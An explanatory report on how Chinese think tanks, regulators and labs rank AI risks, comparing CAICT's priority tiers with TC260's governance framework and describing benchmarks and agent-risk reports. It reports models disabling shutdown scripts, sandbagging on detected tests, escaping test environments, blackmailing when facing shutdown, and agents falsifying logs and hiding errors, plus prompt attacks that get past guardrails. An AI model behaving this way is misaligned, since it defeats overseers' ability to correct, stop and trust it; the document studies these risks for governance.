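# How Chinese Think Tanks and Universities Assess AI Safety

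## Who writes Chinese assessments of AI risk, and the terms they use

Chinese assessments of AI risk come from ministry think tanks, standards committees, state-backed laboratories, university centres and a social enterprise in Beijing. They are reports, standards documents and essays on what could go wrong with AI and what governments and companies should do about it. Many risks recur across the documents, including biased or false output, leaked personal data, banned political content, cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and AI systems that people can no longer control. The writers disagree about which of these deserves attention first.

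Even bodies close to the state differ on how much priority to give loss of control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, acknowledged in late 2025 that people could lose control of very advanced AI. But it gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. TC260, a national standards committee guided by the internet regulator, made preventing loss of control one of the five principles in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In the paragraph just above those principles, however, the committee calls promoting AI innovation the first task.

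In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) counted nearly thirty risks in the previous version of the framework and treated the Communist Party's ranking of them as an open question. Their best clue to that ranking was China's binding AI rules, whose main motive so far has been to control politically sensitive content.

Assessments written abroad often differ again in emphasis. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasted an American debate over whether AI could threaten humanity with a common view among Chinese policymakers that AI is powerful but governable. Two international assessments allow a closer comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with a secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, gathers existing evidence on what general-purpose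 AI can do and what harm could follow. The Singapore Consensus (2025), which came out of a conference of researchers from China, the United States and other countries, sets out which technical problems in AI safety most need research.

### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so the models it covers change as better ones appear. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that people speak of "frontier AI risks" because they tend to link catastrophic risks to these models in particular. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either general-purpose AI, which exists, or artificial general intelligence, which usually implies something far more advanced. "AGI risk" in an English translation may therefore refer to risks from today's chatbots.

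Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. In its 2026 framework, TC260 cites industry reports of smaller incidents of this general kind: models that altered or disabled a shutdown script and kept working, models that detected a test and deliberately did worse, and a model that broke out of its test environment into real outside systems. The committee classifies these as behaviour that departs from expectations, and places AI's possible escape from human control in a separate class of wider social and ethical risks.

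In Sheehan and Singer's English quotation from version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 also warned of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. English-language writers call this risk CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. The worry is that people could use a model to gain knowledge they would otherwise lack.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Chinese documents generally call such models "open-source". The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers, where it can monitor how customers use the model and quickly change the safeguards. TC260 notes that people who download a model's weights may remove or weaken its safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. The committee also criticises closed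 models because the developer alone designs the safeguards and outsiders find them hard to audit.

### The writers and their ties to the state

CAICT is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and has run third-party AI evaluations since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese bodies similar to the British and American AI safety institutes. CAICT writes research reports and blue papers, mainly for the ministry and industry, and tests models on a platform called Fangsheng. A good score helps companies sell their products, which gives them a reason to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has again invited Chinese companies to register for its tests for 2026.

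CAICT also manages an industry alliance of companies and academic institutions, and its reports can have authors from outside the think tank. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that one report had four authors, who came from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

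TC260 (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) belongs to China's national standards body. Its work on AI is guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main online censor and lead regulator of AI services. Companies need CAC review before offering a generative AI product to the public. TC260 writes technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework, a new version of which has come out each September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the third version, lists a cyberspace research academy, a CAC data and technology centre, research institutes and companies among the drafters.

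Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of TC260's framework was mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI developers, although its publication in both Chinese and English might suggest a diplomatic purpose. TC260 had released it during China's cybersecurity week, a few days before a United Nations meeting that would have offered a foreign audience. Version 3.0 also came out during cybersecurity week, on 14 September 2026.

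The state-backed laboratories write mostly for researchers and model developers. Shanghai AI Lab, which the city government funds, exists primarily to advance Chinese AI, but it has also done a good deal of safety work. Its researchers build benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), including SALAD-Bench, which covers toxic content, psychological manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which receives money from the city and the science ministry, runs a testing platform called FlagEval and has co-hosted dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists on extreme risks. Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen has close links to the Chinese military. Its director, Gao Wen, has written in a party newspaper about how humans can stay in control of AI.

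University and academy centres publish policy papers, essays and draft laws. According to Singer and colleagues, academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China's system and often advise senior leaders directly. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing studies policy and organises forums with foreign experts. Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, leads it, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is its honorary chair. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, has led one expert draft of a national AI law, and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law has led another.

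Concordia AI is outside the government and describes itself as a Beijing-based social enterprise. Much of its work is in English and explains China to foreign readers, including the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and the report series *State of AI Safety in China*, whose latest edition appeared on 14 July 2026. The newsletter's archive shows that Concordia AI also runs a platform that tests leading models for severe risks and reports on the trend.

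These groups overlap a good deal. AI Safety in China reported that the director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and that someone from CAICT is a vice-chair. In 2024, CAICT and Concordia AI jointly collected examples of good practice in frontier AI safety. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and Tsinghua all belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China to foreign AI safety institutes. Agreement between two Chinese documents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people may have worked on both.

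### Kinds of document and their authority

None of these documents is a law. A document's title roughly indicates its standing, but the issuing body's name is a better guide.

| Kind of document | What it contains | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | A position on a field of policy | Official policy if the government issues it; expert advice if a think tank does |
| Blue book or blue paper | An expert survey of a field | Advice |
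| Research report | Findings, often with proposals | Advice, sometimes a first step towards a standard |
| Standards framework | A list of risks with matching safeguards | Voluntary guidance for regulators, standards writers and companies |
| Evaluation report | Results of tests on AI models | Evidence, with no legal force |
| Academic essay | An argument under its authors' names | The authors' own |

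The institutions that write these assessments do not set China's binding rules on AI. In a 2024 talk, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described Chinese AI policy as layers, from hard regulation down to voluntary standards. Ng named three binding regulations in *AI Policy in China*, covering recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. According to *AI Safety in China*, the revised Cybersecurity Law had a clause on AI at the end of 2025, but China still had no separate AI law.

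In 2024, at least, TC260 gave severe risks more space in its less authoritative texts. That February it issued a technical document on testing generative AI, which companies largely follow when they assess their own services for the regulator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the document, counted more than 30 specific risks in it. TC260 also asked companies to watch for long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but gave no tests for them. In May it left out these long-term risks when it published the first draft of a national standard on the same subject, a more authoritative kind of text. It discussed them again in September, at some length, in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding.

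Voluntary guidance can also quickly become binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards agency NIST, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. The committee's research reports can also lead to new standards. In a 90-page study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, it proposed eight new standards and marked six as priorities for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

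Evaluation reports and essays are further from rule-making. An evaluation's value depends on its tests and on how free the testers were. The Chinese developer DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI says that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two had fixed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome. An essay's authority depends only on who wrote it, and the writers may be quite junior. Liu and Yuan, research assistants at a Fudan University centre, wrote *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), which discusses whether the world has become safer since the first edition of Bengio's report.

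### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety from accidents and security against attacks or threats to the state. English has no equivalent, so translators have to choose. On the cover of the 2026 framework, TC260 translates it as "safety" in the title (人工智能安全治理框架, *AI Safety Governance Framework*) and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's own name one line below. The English version 1.0, which a European standards project reprinted as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), has "safety" in its title, but its first principle calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. Ding avoids the choice by using "Safety/Security" in his translation of CAICT's title.

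*Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Sheehan's finding that the party's calls for AI to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable historically referred more to national security and sovereign control over the technology than to the technical safety of the systems. Ng said in her talk that in 2024 the official study guide to a major party meeting placed AI safety under public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

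The ambiguity has caused disagreement about what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on *anquan*, translated in the English version as "safety and security". Singer thought the pledge closely resembled foreign thinking on how to prevent catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project urged caution because ten of the seventeen had contributed to a CAC standard that lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and he thought they probably understood the pledge in the same way. His evidence shows that the signatories took the word to include political content, but not that they left out catastrophic risk. Chinese test sets often contain both kinds of question. In the "safety and values" section of BAAI's FlagEval, a model can fail for slandering the Communist Party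 or for writing content that someone could use in a cyberattack.

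## CAICT's view: rank risks by severity, likelihood and maturity

CAICT wants governments and companies to deal first with the harms AI already causes, and to monitor and prepare for those that much more advanced systems might cause. It explains why most clearly in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance whose cover is dated January 2026. CAICT lists insecure data, biased algorithms, false output, emotional dependence on chatbots and polluted training data as problems that nobody has properly solved and that grow as AI spreads through the economy. It thinks they now seriously limit the technology's benefits. It therefore argues for safety partly as a way to promote adoption, as its ties to the industry ministry would suggest.

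CAICT also thinks the rest of the world has turned from broad risks to practical ones, partly because France called its February 2025 summit an "action" summit where earlier hosts had said "safety", and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Neither change is strong evidence. CAICT wrote in 2024 that the British institute's core concerns were the autonomy and misuse of frontier models, and a new name does not show that the institute dropped them.

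For the short and medium term, CAICT wants developers to mark AI-generated content so that others can trace it, make AI decisions explainable in fields such as medicine and finance, and build safety tests for particular industries. It leaves distant risks to the last paragraph of the report, where it writes that AI may one day surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that it is very uncertain whether such a system would act in line with core human interests. Its proposals for these risks are much more general, mainly research on safe design and more international cooperation.

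### From trustworthy AI to loss of control

CAICT published a white paper on AI security in 2018 and, with a research institute of the e-commerce company JD, another on trustworthy AI in July 2021. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) summarizes the 2021 paper as dealing with insecure and opaque algorithms, discriminatory data, unclear liability and privacy leaks. These are problems of ordinary AI products, and all remain on CAICT's list of risks.

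The list grew after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, CAICT's November 2023 blue paper on governing large models discussed sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and people losing control of AI systems. In a July 2024 report on testing such models, CAICT prominently cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the danger of AI "taking over" humanity.

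In its December 2024 report on risk governance, CAICT divided AI safety problems into those inside the technology, such as poisoned training data, and those that come from its use, such as fraud and lost jobs. At the level of humanity as a whole, it worried about the energy AI consumes and the possibility that people could misuse AI capabilities relevant to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. On the second worry, it cited OpenAI's admission that its o1 model had raised the risk of misuse.

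The same report contains an earlier scheme that CAICT wrote for companies to prioritize risks. A company first estimates how much harm each risk could do and how likely that harm is. It then compares the result with what the company and society can accept, given the law, social ethics and the means available for dealing with the risk. A risk has high priority if its severity is far above the acceptable level, medium priority if the two are about equal, and low priority if its severity is far below.

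CAICT advises companies to give each high-priority risk its own team and budget, and to postpone or cancel the system's release if they cannot reduce the risk soon. They can accept a low-priority risk and keep monitoring it. CAICT tells companies to review each risk's priority regularly, since a low-priority risk can become high-priority. It describes the priority tiers in general terms and does not assign loss of control to any of them.

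### Two reports with nearly the same title

CAICT released a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, about two months before the governance report. The two reports are easy to confuse, especially in English. Only the November report has the ranking that puts loss of control at medium-low priority.

The document Ding discusses in ChinAI as the "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report" is a slide version of the January report. The titles match, and so do several details. Both cite the news platform Toutiao, which blocked more than 930,000 low-quality AI-generated items in 2024, and both warn that a model's "value alignment" may fail. The author affiliations Ding lists therefore belong to the governance slides and are not evidence of who wrote the November ranking.

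Ding discussed the November report eight issues later, in the ChinAI issue that announced the 2026 tests. He says it is 40 pages long. But the results he reports for coding models are identical to those in Concordia AI's newsletter, so he and Concordia AI are almost certainly describing the same report.

### How the ranking works

According to Concordia AI's summary in AI Safety in China, the November report sorts AI risks into categories and places "frontier risks" at the level of the model. CAICT divides these into "alignment resistance" and AI that develops self-awareness. Alignment means making a model behave as people intend, so "alignment resistance" suggests a model that resists or undoes this work. CAICT's example of self-awareness is a case of AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because computers constantly exchange data in forms that people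 cannot read, and doing so requires no awareness.

CAICT uses the term "frontier risk" narrowly. Other writers also include help with weapons and large cyberattacks. CAICT covers cyberattacks under its tests of coding models, and the November report does not discuss CBRN.

To decide which risks to govern first, CAICT considers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. The newsletter reports the grades in words, without scores or weights.

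| Priority | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Risk already appears in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low | High | High | Data leaks from chatbot services in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Self-awareness and loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence |
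| Low | Limited | Not stated | Often still at proof of concept | Possibly AI applications in emerging fields, or risks that have not reached the physical world |

"Maturity" seems to refer to the AI technology behind a risk, not the defences against it, since chatbots score high and artificial general intelligence scores low. If so, it overlaps a lot with likelihood. A technology that does not exist yet is immature, and for the same reason is unlikely to cause harm soon. Loss of control therefore scores low on both criteria and ranks below data leaks, even though CAICT considers it far more severe.

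In the 2024 scheme, the second step was to ask how much of a risk society could accept. A company could have argued that a catastrophe is so unacceptable that even a small chance of it deserves high priority. The 2025 scheme drops acceptability and counts likelihood separately, which makes it much harder for a severe but unprecedented risk to rank at the top.

CAICT grades loss of control as "medium-low" but still asks for long-term monitoring of it, and for technical preparation as AI becomes more capable. The grade depends partly on near-term likelihood, so it should go up if the likelihood does. The newsletter's account includes no event or test result that would move the risk up a tier.

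Likelihood is also hard to estimate. In the January report, CAICT wrote that companies struggle to calculate the probability that AI will displace workers or that someone will use it for biological or chemical weapons. It also acknowledged that its analysis is based on current technology and on risks that have already appeared, and that people's view of AI safety would have to keep changing. These limits make a grade that depends on low likelihood less reliable.

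The top row has an empty cell because CAICT gives no example of a high-priority risk. Readers therefore can't tell from the ranking what CAICT most wants governments to act on, and its tests are a better guide to its priorities.

### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT tested 15 open-weight models that write and edit computer code. According to Ding's list in ChinAI, nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two were from DeepSeek. CAICT was concerned that such models could make large cyberattacks possible with little or no human work. It released the first results in July 2025 and the full results with the November report.

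The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words. The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and for misuse, such as malware. In its later description of the test set, CAICT says it built risky samples from pieces of real open-source projects and combined them with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The set has more than 15,000 items and covers nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 types of attack.

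CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. Its overall grade for the group was medium. AI Safety in China gives these figures for the separate tasks:

- When writing code from a description, the models gave non-experts working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could have done real harm without any changes.
- They rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks.
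- They resisted malicious requests to rewrite code 53.7% of the time, so they failed nearly half the time.
- They made errors in explaining code, but CAICT thought this task offered less scope for misuse.

The safeguards performed poorly against something people could already do with the models at the time. These results fit the description of a high-priority risk better than anything else in the report, although CAICT does not say so. The newsletter also describes the amount of testing as a sign that CAICT pays particular attention to cybersecurity.

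The danger the models added is harder to judge, because neither newsletter mentions a comparison group of non-experts working without a model, who might have found usable attack code elsewhere. Writing attack code is also only one part of breaking into a system. PACEbench, a test from Shanghai AI Lab and two partners, had seven leading models attack simulated networks. According to AI Safety in China, the models completed some simple tasks with a single weakness, did much worse on complex networks and never got past real defences. The researchers concluded in 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks, but models have become much more capable since.

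CAICT also withheld information that customers would need. Ding notes in ChinAI that most of its results are anonymous, including those of the two high-risk models. Only six of the 15 models came from developers other than Alibaba, so at least three of the nine medium-risk models must have been Alibaba's. A company choosing between the 15 would learn little else about which to avoid.

### The AI Safety Benchmark

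The coding test is part of the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT launched in April 2024 with the industry alliance it manages. By CAICT's count, the benchmark had more than 500,000 test inputs on content at the end of that year, covering social ethics, information leaks, and material that companies must not produce. A separate part used more than 80 prompt-attack templates and several dozen attacks that combined text and images.

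The first version also had two unusual items, which Ding translates in ChinAI as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates the first as "appeals for rights" and suggests that both items may reflect concern about loss of control. The difference matters because seeking power is close to what people fear about loss of control, while an appeal for rights may be repeated from a novel. Under either translation, the test apparently scored what a model wrote, which is weak evidence of what it would do if it could act.

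The benchmark narrowed for one quarterly update, but this did not last. CAICT's update for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, dealt only with hallucination, a model's tendency to produce false or unfounded output. Ding concluded that the benchmark's scope had shrunk, but withdrew this in ChinAI after finding coding results from July 2025 that he had missed.

Much of CAICT's work is still about hallucination, which it divides into two kinds. An answer can conflict with the facts, which testers check against authoritative sources, or with what the user has supplied or said earlier in the conversation. CAICT found hallucination rates above 10% in language models and above 30% in models that also handle images or other media. It considers hallucination hard to eliminate because current models generate likely text from patterns in their training data without truly understanding it.

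The November report also includes a finding by CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group that 6% of the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before its answer touched on sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss it. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model, which it did not name, had a 200% increase in its rate of harmful output under attacks designed to induce it. Ding also writes in ChinAI that Peking University researchers found that certain inputs could make R1 reason without stopping.

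By January 2026 the benchmark had doubled to more than one million test items, and CAICT had reorganised it as version 2.0, with five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier. The January report gives figures for hallucination but no results for frontier risk.

This fits CAICT's comparison of Chinese and foreign benchmarks in the November report. CAICT says the two use similar methods, but foreign tests put more weight on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests put more on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. A Chinese company has a practical reason to want compliance tests, because it needs to show regulators that its product complies.

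CAICT scheduled its 2026 tests for June and July, after which it planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Ding picked out examples from each of the five categories in ChinAI:

| Category in the 2026 round | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Safety inside the AI system | Coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | AI smartphones |
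| AI used for security | Automation of security work by AI agents |
| AI infrastructure | How autonomously AI writes code |

None of these examples directly tests for loss of control. The autonomous coding example comes closest, since people have fewer chances to intervene when a system does more work alone, but CAICT lists it under infrastructure. That same summer, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started to build a safety benchmark for AI models. The benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are also among the present-day harms that CAICT wants to tackle first.

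### Signs of more attention to frontier risks

CAICT has also asked companies to do more about frontier risks than its ranking might suggest. At WAIC, the annual AI conference in Shanghai, CAICT president Yu Xiaohui led the release of *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a framework of safety commitments for Chinese industry. It builds on the December 2024 safety pledge and adds the aims of cooperating internationally on AI safety and preventing frontier risks. CAICT released it with Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and other bodies.

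The pledge has also gained some substance. By the January report, 22 companies had signed, up from the original 17. Eighteen companies had disclosed what they were doing to keep their promises, and CAICT counted 43 examples of practice across six areas, including frontier safety research. However, the companies chose what to disclose, and CAICT suggests independent testing to check whether such disclosures are true and the measures work.

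In the January report, CAICT also gives more evidence about control than its ranking suggests. It cites Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, which found that OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 tests even after being told to allow it. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs when faced with shutdown, and research in which models behaved more safely when being tested. CAICT discusses this evidence in its chapter on the industry's current challenges, under the heading of models whose behaviour becomes hard to control.

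CAICT also recommends specific countermeasures. Developers can hide a safety test inside an ordinary task, so that a model has less chance to adapt its behaviour, and monitor a model's written reasoning together with its answers. CAICT also tells developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept. It cites OpenAI's framework, which allows the company to release only models at or below a certain risk level.

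These passages do not strictly contradict the November ranking. CAICT gave its medium-low grade to loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence, and a model that disables a shutdown script in a laboratory is a much smaller problem. But resistance to shutdown may be an early form of the larger problem. If so, the technology is more mature than the grade implies, and the likelihood of losing control is worth reassessing. CAICT does not make this connection. It treats misbehaving models as a current problem and AI that surpasses humans as a distant one.

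The January report has no new tiers, and no CAICT safety report from late 2026 has been found, so it is unclear whether CAICT would still give loss of control the same grade.

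## The regulators' view: one list for content, data, national security and loss of control

China's internet regulator (the CAC) and the standards committee TC260 list AI risks together, rather than in tiers as CAICT does, and treat them as a single security problem for the state to manage. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework counts illegal chatbot output, leaked personal data, foreign bans on chip exports and AI systems that escape human control as kinds of *anquan* risk.

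The state leads this system but shares the work with companies. According to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, republished by China National Radio, government departments write the rules and standards and monitor risks under version 3.0. Companies carry the main responsibility and must build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. Li Yangchun, who works at a cyberspace research academy that helped to draft the framework, said in the report that the system of checks combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

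The framework is voluntary, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told CCTV that regulators may use it as a benchmark when supervising AI products, according to interview excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, argued that the CAC had become slower to issue binding rules and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

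The CAC has since issued binding rules. In April 2026, it and four other agencies banned services that offer minors a virtual partner or family member, AI Safety in China reported. TC260 had raised emotional dependence on AI seven months earlier in version 2.0 of its framework, but the timing alone does not show that the framework led to the ban.

Some of version 3.0's language comes from Xi Jinping. At WAIC in July 2026, Xi called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is safe and controllable, according to People's Daily. TC260 made this phrase a guiding principle of the new version. It also wrote in the preface that it was seeking answers to four "questions of the times", apparently from the same speech. People's Daily quotes Xi as asking how humans should get along with machines that begin to think, how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance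 can keep up when technology challenges ethics.

### The five principles

In version 3.0, TC260 sets out these principles, here under its own English titles:

1. "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety." Regulators give companies room to experiment, for example in "sandboxes" where they can try out new products under supervision, but act promptly against serious risks.
2. "Risk-oriented and agile governance." Regulators follow the technology closely, grade its risks and match the safeguards to the grade.
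3. "Integrating technology and management for coordinated response." Technical fixes and management rules work together, and model developers, service providers and users each have their own duties.
4. "Promoting openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits." China coordinates rules and standards with other countries through bodies such as the World AI Cooperation Organization.
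5. "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control." Laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response keep AI under human control at all times.

The fifth principle covers both deliberate misuse and AI that misbehaves by itself. TC260 singles out AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) had only four principles, and none was about loss of control. In its first principle, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In 2026, it reversed the order of these three and added risks to humanity's survival and development. The list now runs from the individual up to humanity, so the new order doesn't show that national security now matters less. TC260 also now says it will study shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI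 risks, a commitment missing from the 2024 principles.

### Three classes of risk

TC260 bases its classes on three ways of looking at AI. As a technology, AI has defects, which create inherent risks. As a tool, it can be used badly, which creates application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it can change society itself, which creates derivative risks. (The English table of contents calls this last class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.)

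Inherent risks include false output, poisoned training data and safety mechanisms that fail. TC260 also counts foreign export controls as inherent risks, because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software. They fit poorly in this category, since they are decisions by foreign governments and have little to do with any flaw in AI.

Application risks include agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people because of sensor or model errors, and cyberattacks by people who could not have carried them out without AI. Derivative risks include effects on social structure, the environment and ethics, and the possible loss of human control over AI.

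Problems of control appear in all three classes of risk. The inherent risks include models that ignore instructions or hide their abilities from testers. Among the application risks, TC260 describes an agent with a legitimate task that breaks the rules, forms the intention to attack a computer system and carries out the attack by itself. TC260 says this could cause large cyber incidents without warning, and that advanced models have repeatedly broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. The derivative risks include AI escaping human control. Regulators can work on the first two problems now, whatever they think of the third. CAICT treated misbehaving models and loss of control more separately.

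The best argument for one list is that a single technical failure can cause very different harms. TC260 warns that attackers can insert instructions that get a model past its guardrails (the filters and other protections around it) and make it produce illegal information. In China, that can include banned political content, but the same method might also make the model produce malware or weapons advice. A regulator that already tests guardrails for political reasons could use many of the same tools to test for the other dangers.

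Political censorship mostly requires checking what a model writes. This works less well for agents, which can do harm through their actions while describing them as harmless. TC260's examples include models that detected a test and deliberately performed worse, so a good test result may not show how a model will behave in use.

### How to grade a risk

TC260's framework names three dimensions for grading: the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it. The grade determines how strong the safeguards should be. The grading principles are in Appendix 1.

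Suppose that a power company wants an AI agent to manage repairs on its network, and is worried that the agent has too many permissions. The grading would go roughly as follows:

1. Identify the risk. Excessive permissions are an application risk in TC260's list, because the agent could use tools or carry out sensitive operations without authorisation.
2. Consider the setting. A wrong command in a power network could cut off electricity to hospitals and homes. The same mistake by an agent that books meeting rooms would be a nuisance.
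3. Consider the level of intelligence. If the agent only suggests repairs, an engineer can reject a bad suggestion. If it plans and carries out the work alone, people have less time to catch a mistake, which points to a higher grade.
4. Consider the scale. A trial at one substation affects few customers, while an agent that works across a whole province could repeat its mistake everywhere.
5. Choose the safeguards. For the trial, the company might limit the agent's access and keep a log of its actions. For the province, it might also require human approval for important commands and install an emergency stop.

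So the same risk can get a high grade in one place and a low grade in another. This makes the framework more useful to a company with a particular product, but it doesn't show which risks the government as a whole cares about most.

TC260's three dimensions don't include near-term likelihood, the criterion that lowered the priority of loss of control in CAICT's tiers. But scale could also lower its priority. AI developers sometimes use their most capable models only inside the company. Such a model would score high on intelligence but low on scale, even if it were the one most likely to escape control. TC260's wording does allow for other dimensions.

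SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the grading principles as one of the two main changes in that version. But in version 1.0, TC260 already wanted regulators to grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and to test them according to their level of risk. It also wanted an official register of systems above a certain computing capacity or in certain industries. Sheehan and Singer found the grading in version 2.0 fairly general and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that TC260 expected regulators in each sector to adapt it.

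China still lacks some of the tests that grading requires. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the CCTV report on China National Radio's site that the country urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails.

### AI agents

In the CCTV interview excerpted in China Daily, Wen said that version 3.0 pays more attention to agents because AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. What an agent does in a computer system can now have direct effects in the physical world. TC260 gives agents their own risk management framework in Appendix 2, which is the longest of the three appendices. In the main text, TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups:

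- Identity and permissions: someone steals an agent's credentials or impersonates it, or the agent has more access than it needs.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts away from the task, or follows a goal that an attacker has substituted.
- Tools: an attacker takes over a tool or poisons the data it returns.
- Memory: the agent keeps information it should have deleted, remembers it wrongly, or loses it to a thief.

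These groups resemble those in the 90-page report on agents that TC260 published some months earlier. According to AI Safety in China, the committee identified 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, and proposed measures against each. Most of the threats were practical problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another.

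The report also addresses control, though less directly. TC260 proposed limits on agents' actions and autonomy, and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI took these measures as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. The measures would also help with ordinary faults, so they are fairly weak evidence of the committee's views on more extreme cases.

AI Safety in China expects a basic standard for agent security to come first. The other proposals include standards for testing agents, connecting them securely and managing several agents that work together. Earlier in 2026, the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had led Chinese cybersecurity authorities to issue a series of separate warnings. According to the newsletter, the report is a move towards a more systematic approach.

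Limits on permissions may not be enough. The same issue of the newsletter describes an experiment by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, in which researchers gave agents tasks that could be completed only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten leading models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors. The researchers had designed the situations to elicit misbehavior, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday use. But an agent with permission to write to a log can also falsify it, and people who rely on that log may not notice.

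### What changed from 2024 to 2026

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future danger, last among the ethical risks | First item in an appendix on trustworthy AI | One of the five principles, with related risks in all three classes |
| CBRN misuse | Help for non-experts, under dual-use technology | A warning about extremists who use AI to retrieve weapons knowledge | A general commitment to study shared rules for catastrophic risks |
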